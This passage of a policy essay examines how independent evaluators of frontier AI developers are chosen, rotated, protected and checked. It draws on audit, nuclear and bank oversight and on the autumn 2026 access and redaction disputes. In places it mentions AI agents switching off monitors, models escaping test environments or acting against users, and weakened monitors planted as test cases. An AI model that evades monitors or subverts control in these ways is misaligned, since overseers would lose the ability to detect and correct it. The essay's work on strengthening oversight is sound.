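By contrast, Portuguese data from 2009 to 2020 suggest rotating audit firms rather than partners. Compulsory changes of firm were associated with better stock market performance, but changes of partner were not. Share prices depend on many things besides the audit, though, so this is weaker evidence than a measure based on the accounts would be.

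Changing firms can also do harm. In the Netherlands, errors were more likely in a firm's first year with a client. Firms had offered discounts to win the most lucrative clients, which may have made the problem worse by leaving less money for careful work. Even so, the Dutch rule has become popular, including among auditors.

*Study on the Audit Directive*, by the Brussels research institute ECMI, found that the European reforms made auditors more independent but didn't increase competition as intended. The four largest firms kept most of the market, and smaller firms were less likely to bid for complex clients or win them. Members of companies' audit committees said rotation had improved audit quality, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. Since audit committees help choose the new firm, they may be inclined to judge it favorably.

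The case for rotating individual evaluators is stronger than the case for rotating the organisations they work for. Europe's experience suggests that compulsory rotation alone won't produce new evaluators able to take on a client as complex as a frontier developer.

### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally two at a site with one or two reactors. They resemble embedded AI evaluators more closely than financial auditors do, because they work at the plant every day for years.

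From 1997 to September 2025, the NRC limited each posting to seven years to keep inspectors objective, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The NRC then raised the limit to ten years. Inspectors live near their plants, and Hanson (2025) wrote in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that forcing them to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled. The NRC gave the same reason in its decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). It asked its staff to assess how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not how it affects objectivity.

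NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) closes some obvious ways around the limit. A promotion at the same site doesn't restart the time limit, and inspectors should not normally return to a plant where they have already served. A regional administrator can make an exception after the inspector has spent at least four years in other posts. One consideration is whether the plant's senior managers have changed since the inspector left, presumably because the inspector is then less likely to have friends among them.

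The agency's staff argued that a longer limit was safe because other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* describes several. Resident inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Managers observe each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and consider, for example, whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant's staff say. They also look for antagonism towards the plant, which the NRC treats, like favouritism, as a failure of objectivity.

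These safeguards are easier to skip than a fixed limit. In its review of 2025, the NRC (2026) gave itself a red rating, the worst possible, on whether inspectors were staying objective by gaining experience at other sites. It blamed that year's government shutdown.

### Bank examiners

*Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), compares how three regulators rotate the people who supervise large banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) rotate the people in key roles every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates its lead examiners too, but not its case managers, who review the examiners' reports and can change them.

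The audit office interviewed FDIC examiners who worked on four banks. Examiners at two of the banks said that managers had changed or deleted important findings without consulting them. These accounts don't show that long postings were the cause, but the audit office advised the FDIC to rotate case managers to help prevent them from becoming too close to the banks. The FDIC rejected the advice. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the office repeated it in 2026.

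A rotation rule for AI evaluators should cover everyone who can alter the conclusions, including managers who never visit the developer. If it covered only the embedded team, a director at the evaluator's office could deal with the same developer for a decade.

However, rotation doesn't make anyone act on what examiners find. The Federal Reserve identified many problems at Silicon Valley Bank but took no enforcement action until the bank was close to collapse in 2023. The audit office thinks a lack of enforceable rules on how banks are governed may have contributed to the delay.

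### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period temporarily bars an evaluator from taking a job with a company it has assessed. The OCC's version, in eCFR's *One-year post-employment restrictions* (2011), applies to anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for two or more of their last twelve months at the agency. For a year after leaving, they may not knowingly accept pay from that bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant. The Federal Reserve's rule, also in the eCFR (2011), is much the same. If someone breaks the rule, the regulator must start proceedings that can remove them from the bank, according to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005).

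The rule lets junior examiners join the bank immediately, along with any senior examiner who gave up that role eleven months before leaving the agency. It also lets senior examiners go straight to a rival bank. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an AI rule could also cover the assessed developer's competitors, which would make it harder for a rival to learn the developer's secrets by hiring its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people who leave a developer also wait before auditing it.

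A one-year wait reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. Suppose an evaluator could earn $500,000 a year more at the developer. The wait would cut the gain over the next five years from $2.5 million to $2 million. It may help more by making a deal harder to arrange. The developer would have to promise a job a year ahead, and by then much of what the evaluator knew about its systems might be out of date.

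Charnock and colleagues warn that cooling-off periods limit people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. Private cooling-off agreements might also be unenforceable in California, where many developers and evaluators have their offices, because the state voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. Bank regulators don't have this problem because their cooling-off rule is based on federal law.

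American auditing rules instead restrict the firm, which can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. In AI, restricting the individual is safer, because under a rule like the American one a developer could disqualify a strict evaluator by hiring one of its staff into a top job.

### How many evaluators rotation needs

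Suppose an organisation may assess a developer for *T* years and must then stay away for *G* years. Each cycle lasts *T* + *G* years, and the organisation covers *T* of them. To have an evaluator at all times, the developer therefore needs at least

(*T* + *G*) / *T*

eligible evaluators in each field, rounded up. With two years on and four years off, that is 6 / 2, or three.

Evaluators can work elsewhere during their years away from a developer. Three evaluators could cover three developers, each moving to the next developer every two years and returning to the first after four years away. This works only if none of the evaluators has a conflict of interest with any of the developers. Each evaluator would also move from one company to its direct competitor, so developers would want strong guarantees of confidentiality.

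The minimum leaves no choice of successor. With three evaluators on this schedule, one has just finished at the developer and another finished two years ago, so only the third can take over. To choose among *c* candidates at every change, the developer needs

*G* / *T* (rounded up) + *c*

eligible evaluators. The table uses three candidates, the number suggested earlier for a lottery that can survive one withdrawal.

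| Years on | Years off | Minimum number of evaluators | Number needed for three candidates at each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 (American lead audit partners) | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 (EU audit firms) | 2 | 4 |

In the earlier example of ten evaluators and four developers, only evaluators 3, 5 and 7 would be eligible to evaluate developer W once the busy ones became free. If evaluator 7 went first and evaluator 5 second, evaluator 3 would have to come next, and the order would then repeat. If one of the three dropped out, W would have no eligible evaluator for two years out of every six unless the administrator relaxed the rule.

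### Predictable successors

Rotation loses some of its value when the developer knows which evaluator is next. The developer can befriend that evaluator or try to disqualify it. This can also happen when evaluators take turns at single assessments, but long terms give the developer more time to do it.

An evaluator may also feel less pressure to be careful if it knows who will replace it. Audit partners in China seem to have become more careful when someone new was about to review their work. But if two organisations keep replacing each other at the same developer, each has a reason to overlook what the other missed, because the other will soon review its work. They could do this without discussing it.

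Drawing the successor at random shortly before the change would help with both problems, but it would leave less time for a handover. The NRC lets a new inspector start at a reactor site up to 12 months before the old one leaves. At nuclear fuel facilities, the NRC (2026) typically allows about three months. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out a formal process for handing over duties, so that new inspectors know the site well enough to do the job. An AI administrator could complete security checks on every candidate, then draw the successor about three months before the change.

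### Staggered terms or a full change

Suppose six evaluators work at a developer, each for a two-year term. If all six leave on the same day, nobody on the new team will have any experience with the developer's systems. If two leave every eight months instead, each new pair will join two people who have been there for eight months and two who have been there for sixteen.

When evaluators' terms are staggered, someone on the team always knows where the developer keeps its records and which problems it promised to fix. Staggering doesn't reduce the total time lost while newcomers learn the job. If each newcomer needs three months to become useful, a team of six loses 18 of its 144 person-months every two years, whether the terms are staggered or all end together.

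The drawback of staggered terms is that newcomers learn from the people they will replace. If existing members have stopped worrying about a weakness in the developer's monitoring, new members may soon stop worrying too. Replacing the whole team at once gives a more independent second look. A team with staggered terms could get some of that independence by having newcomers examine a sample of the evidence and write down their concerns before their colleagues brief them.

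### Rotation at a frontier developer

Charnock and colleagues say that rotating evaluators between successive reviews would reduce bias from familiarity and the risk that a developer captures its evaluator. But they add that rotation interrupts continuity, requires newcomers to learn systems specific to that developer, and is possible only if the evaluators have enough staff.

They think continuous assessment is probably already justified because developers' systems change so quickly. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A permanent presence avoids gaps between reviews and the work of setting up a new engagement each time. Evaluators also spend a larger share of a short term learning the job. If that takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year term, an eighth of a two-year term and a twentieth of a five-year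 term.

Yet rapid change also weakens the argument for very long terms. A nuclear inspector's knowledge of a reactor may stay useful for decades, but an AI evaluator's knowledge of a monitoring system could be obsolete after the next redesign, while friendships with the developer's staff last longer. An evaluator with five years at a company might therefore know little more about its current systems than one with two years, but would know more about its past promises and mistakes.

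The shortage of qualified evaluators makes it hard to rotate organisations, and rotating individuals also takes many people. If evaluators spend two years at a developer and then four years away from it, each seat on the team needs three qualified people, so six seats need 18. Those 18 could fill six seats at each of three developers by moving between them, but a small nonprofit would struggle to supply them all.

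The rule should also count an evaluator's total time at a developer, as the NRC does for inspectors at a site. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI is due to last only four months. If the count restarted with each new contract, the same people could return year after year without reaching a two-year limit.

Where rotation isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the evaluator's organisation who aren't embedded with the developer periodically review the findings. This needs far fewer people than rotation and keeps the embedded team's knowledge in place. The reviewers have no friends to protect on the developer's staff, provided they don't deal with the company in other ways. They would need access to the underlying evidence, because they couldn't tell from the draft report alone what the team had left out. They would depend less on the embedded team's selection if they chose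 some transcripts and interview notes themselves, at random.

But these reviewers still work for an organisation that may want the developer to invite it back, so their review can correct for one evaluator's friendships but not for that shared interest.

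## Protecting the findings and checking the evaluators

The public can remain uninformed even when the evaluator is independent and fairly paid. Suppose the evaluator finds a serious flaw in the system that monitors the developer's AI agents. The developer could withhold the logs that show how bad the flaw is, redact the paragraph that describes it, delay the report until a new model makes it outdated, or read the report and do nothing. Rules on selection, payment and rotation protect the evaluator's judgement, but they don't stop the developer from doing any of this.

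### From the test plan to the published report

Eight safeguards protect an evaluator's findings at different stages, and a published report often contains signs that one was missing.

| Safeguard | What a report may look like without it |
|---|---|
| Plan fixed before testing | Pass marks first appear next to the results |
| Right to information | "The developer told us" where a reader would expect "we checked" |
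| Record of refused requests | A vague line about limited access, with no list |
| Narrow grounds for redaction | Firm conclusions beside gaps where the evidence should be |
| Editorial control | A summary milder than the findings below it |
| Publication of dissent | One agreed conclusion, even on questions that divide experts |
| Escalation to a board or regulator | Open recommendations with no named recipient or deadline |
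| Legal protection | Cautious generalities about serious flaws, or no report at all |

These signs justify questions rather than accusations. A summary may be mild because the evaluator found little.

The evaluation plan sets out the questions, the tests and the results that would count as a failure. The evaluator should file it with someone the developer doesn't control. Otherwise, either side could change what counts as a failure after seeing the results. Apollo Research proposes building assessments around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator would try to confirm or disprove. For example, a developer might claim that its monitor would catch any agent that tried to switch the monitor off.

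Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She objects that companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She would rather the evidence were public, so that people could argue about it and develop standards. Both positions can be right about different claims. An evaluator can plan a test of a monitor today, but a claim that a model is unlikely to seize control needs open-ended investigation. The plan should leave time for that investigation, and the evaluator should date and explain every change to the plan.

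Once testing starts, the evaluator needs a right to information. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer give evaluators any information they request or tell them its specific reason for refusing. A list of refusals lets readers see what information the evaluator didn't receive, but the evaluator still has to decide how a refusal should affect its verdict.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, describes the dilemma in a post on the forum LessWrong. If the evaluator makes its best guess about what it couldn't see, a developer with unusually bad practices does better by hiding them. If it assumes the worst, its ratings stop being honest estimates, and the developer can tell its staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices, had a similar problem. It marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed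 little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible to them. An evaluator could avoid the choice by publishing two ratings, one based on its best guess and one that assumes the withheld evidence is bad.

Redaction is harder to limit than refusal because some secrets deserve protection. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. Charnock and colleagues would also have the evaluator say whether each redaction matters to its conclusions. A right to redact anything non-public, by contrast, covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for conclusions that rest on facts the report doesn't state.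 Readers of such a report have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so it matters even more who chose the evaluator.

Editorial control covers the wording, order and emphasis of whatever remains. It still allows the developer time to fix a flaw before publication, as OpenAI asks. Software security researchers commonly give companies 90 days. But the period needs a fixed end, or a developer could delay a report by taking longer to fix the flaw.

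Evaluators also need permission to disagree with developers in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A joint statement could have left out METR's concern about the threshold and reported only the agreement.

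If a developer ignores a serious finding, the evaluator needs somewhere else to take it. Charnock and colleagues would have the evaluator go first to a senior employee who is formally accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing Anthropic's directors. As the system matures, evaluators would take the worst unresolved cases to a government body. The evaluator should contact the board directly, because the managers who would otherwise pass on the concern may be responsible for the release it would delay.

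An oversight body also needs the company to respond to its decisions. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* recommends independent bodies that publish their decisions with reasons. Some decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. However, only a government can force a developer to act against its own board's wishes.

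Legal protection supports all the other safeguards, because an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may give up rights that its contract guarantees. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, which summarises an October 2024 workshop, notes that people who look for flaws in ordinary software had legal protections that evaluators of general-purpose AI lacked. The September letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Confidentiality agreements should also leave evaluators free to answer courts and regulators.

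### The disputes of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customers' data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

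A week later, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic had argued in the October announcement that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who share what they can along with their reasoned conclusions.

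The terms partly address Aswad's doubt, since a company can't bury a report it has no power to veto. But Anthropic still has the final say on redactions, so a passage METR thinks should be public stays hidden unless embarrassment leads Anthropic to restore it. Anthropic also chose METR and offered these terms voluntarily.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. The terms let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", which was broader than the terms it had announced in October. The agreement may have been made before that announcement, which would explain the difference, since Cotra wrote in November that her METR colleagues had been working on the assessment for a few months. METR published a table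 of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same and add to the risk METR was measuring. The removal is also commercially convenient for Anthropic, and the public can't tell how much each motive contributed. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR picked the right one.

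Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He wanted fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors. A second evaluator with the same access could check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

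METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. The confidential version put the central estimate just below that figure. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much uncertainty it omitted.

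The argument at OpenAI has been about access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the evaluator's four-month pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definite finding.

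Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and the public is already benefiting from it. If Apollo eventually reports that it found no sign of models subverting control, readers will know to ask whether it could have found any. But this right only lets Apollo describe a restriction. To get one removed, Apollo would need a board or regulator willing to overrule OpenAI's managers.

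### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Even a complete, unredacted report achieves little if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond. The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, of which the team classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

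Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The team looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, for example, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The study can't distinguish this from a case in which they fixed none of the 154, but repeating the original tests on each developer's later models could. If most of the problems were gone, companies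 would mainly need to be more open about their fixes, but if most remained, the evaluations would have had little effect on safety.

Governments also made limited use of the findings. The team documented some influence on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Casper also co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' paper and signed the September letter, so his support for stronger oversight predates these results, but others can easily check the counts.

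As a simple first step, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it plans to adopt and how, then report periodically on its progress. The evaluator would use its own quarterly reports to list any recommendations that remained open. With both documents, outsiders wouldn't have to guess whether the developer had fixed a problem without announcing it.

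### Back-checks and cases with known answers

Someone has to check the evaluators, because safeguards for findings protect bad evaluators as well as good ones. An evaluator with full editorial control can publish careless work, and redactions that protect the developer's secrets can also hide the evaluator's mistakes.

A back-check repeats a random sample of an evaluator's work, as engineering colleges did with the Gujarat auditors' readings. Shlegeris distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, which helps in applying back-checks to AI. To check a fact, such as how often a model escapes from a test environment, a second team runs the same test on the same version of the model. To check an analysis, a second team reads the same file without seeing the first team's conclusion, and the administrator compares the two conclusions.

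Honest teams will often get different results from the same test. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs and two teams each run the test 100 times, one could easily find three cases and the other eight. The administrator should therefore look for differences too large to be due to chance, or for small ones that keep favouring the developer. Back-checkers can use fairly small samples. If an evaluator has misjudged 10% of its transcripts, a back-checker who rereads ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one who rereads 30 has a 96% chance. The evaluator shouldn't know in advance which transcripts the back-checker will choose.

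Back-checks show only that two teams disagree, while cases with known answers show which is right. The administrator can slip these cases into an evaluator's ordinary work to measure its usual care rather than its best effort in an examination. For embedded evaluators, a few people at the developer would have to help plant the cases, for instance by weakening a monitor in a test copy of the system. They might tip off an evaluator they liked, so the administrator shouldn't rely on planted cases alone.

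### An evaluator that passes 18 systems out of 20

An administrator can also compare how strict evaluators are. Suppose that a pool's evaluators pass 60% of the systems they assess, but one evaluator passes 18 out of 20. With the same standards as its peers, it would pass 12 on average. The chance that it would pass exactly *k* of the 20 is

C(20, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* systems from 20. This gives 0.31% for 18 passes, 0.05% for 19 and 0.004% for 20. The chance of 18 or more is therefore about 0.36%, or one in 277.

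That calculation assumes that the evaluator's systems were typical. Suppose instead that half of all systems are well built and pass 90% of the time, while the other half are badly built and pass 30% of the time. The average is still 60%. If developers can choose their evaluator, and only those with well-built systems choose this one, it will pass 18 out of 20 on average even if it is as strict as every other evaluator, so its record would not show whether it is lenient.

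Random assignment rules out this explanation. Each system the evaluator receives is equally likely to be well or badly built, so each has a 60% chance of passing under the common standard, and the figure of one in 277 applies. Developers' choices can no longer make an evaluator look more or less strict than it is.

An unusual pass rate is a good reason to back-check more of the evaluator's work, but it shouldn't lead straight to a penalty. In a pool of ten equally strict evaluators, there is about a 3.6% chance that at least one will pass 18 or more of 20 models. The peers' 60% pass rate is also an estimate. If their true rate were 70%, a single evaluator would pass 18 or more about 3.5% of the time. Models from the same developer may share strengths, so 20 assessments can provide less information than 20 independent ones. The evaluator might also be right more often than its peers, if they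 raise many false alarms.

The method also misses many lenient evaluators. One that passes 80% of systems would reach 18 passes out of 20 only about 21% of the time. If six evaluators shared 20 assessments a year, each would need about six years to complete 20. Administrators could learn more quickly by giving all the evaluators the same set of transcripts, because differences between the systems then couldn't explain differences between the verdicts.

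Verdicts also have to mean the same thing before anyone can compare them. The Frontier Model Forum says that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the evaluator. Comparing evaluators only within a level would keep them from looking lenient just because they did a quick check. Shlegeris warns that easy comparisons between companies make developers less willing to share secrets, and notes that METR deliberately made its *Frontier Risk Report* hard to use for such comparisons. An administrator could avoid much of this problem by keeping each developer's scores confidential and publishing only the comparison of evaluators.

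### Inspection, loss of designation and the checker's own checks

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator funded partly by fees from listed companies, inspects auditors rather than the companies they audit. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, partly by risk and partly at random. They read working papers, question staff and publish the deficiencies they find. But the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, which gives firms a strong reason to fix them.

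An inspector of AI evaluators could work similarly without retesting any models. It would check whether the evaluator followed its plan, pressed for information the developer refused to share, and described redactions honestly. It would also read enough transcripts to see whether they supported the evaluator's conclusions. This would have been especially valuable for METR's autumn assessment, because an inspector could have read the evidence that the public couldn't. Contracts between developers and evaluators would have to allow the inspection, and the inspector would have the same duty of confidentiality as the evaluator.

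The heaviest penalty is loss of designation, which removes an evaluator from the pool. The overseer should reserve it for deliberate falsification or repeated failures, because regulators that depend on a few large firms find it hard to close one. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, gave up its audit licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. Its collapse left four large accounting firms instead of five, which made threats to close another less believable. Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. The overseer could bar an evaluator from one field, or require a second organisation to review all its reports for a year. If an evaluator lost its designation, someone would have to re-examine the systems it had recently passed.

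Inspectors can be compromised too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because it had used leaked information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect. Some of the leaks came from people who had moved, or hoped to move, from the regulator to the firm. Inspectors of AI evaluators therefore need the same conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods as the evaluators, and should reveal which files they will review as late as possible.

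The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the audit regulator by appointing its board, approving its budget and rules, and hearing appeals against its penalties. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues propose that one body both designate evaluators and check that they still qualify. That saves money, but a body that has designated a poor evaluator may be slow to acknowledge its mistake. A separate public auditor, such as the congressional office that criticised the FDIC's supervision of banks, could re-examine a sample of the designating body's inspections. The designating body could also publish which evaluator it assigned to each system, how it made the assignment, and the evaluator's verdict. Outside researchers could then repeat the pass-rate comparison and ask why nobody had investigated an evaluator with an unusual pass rate.
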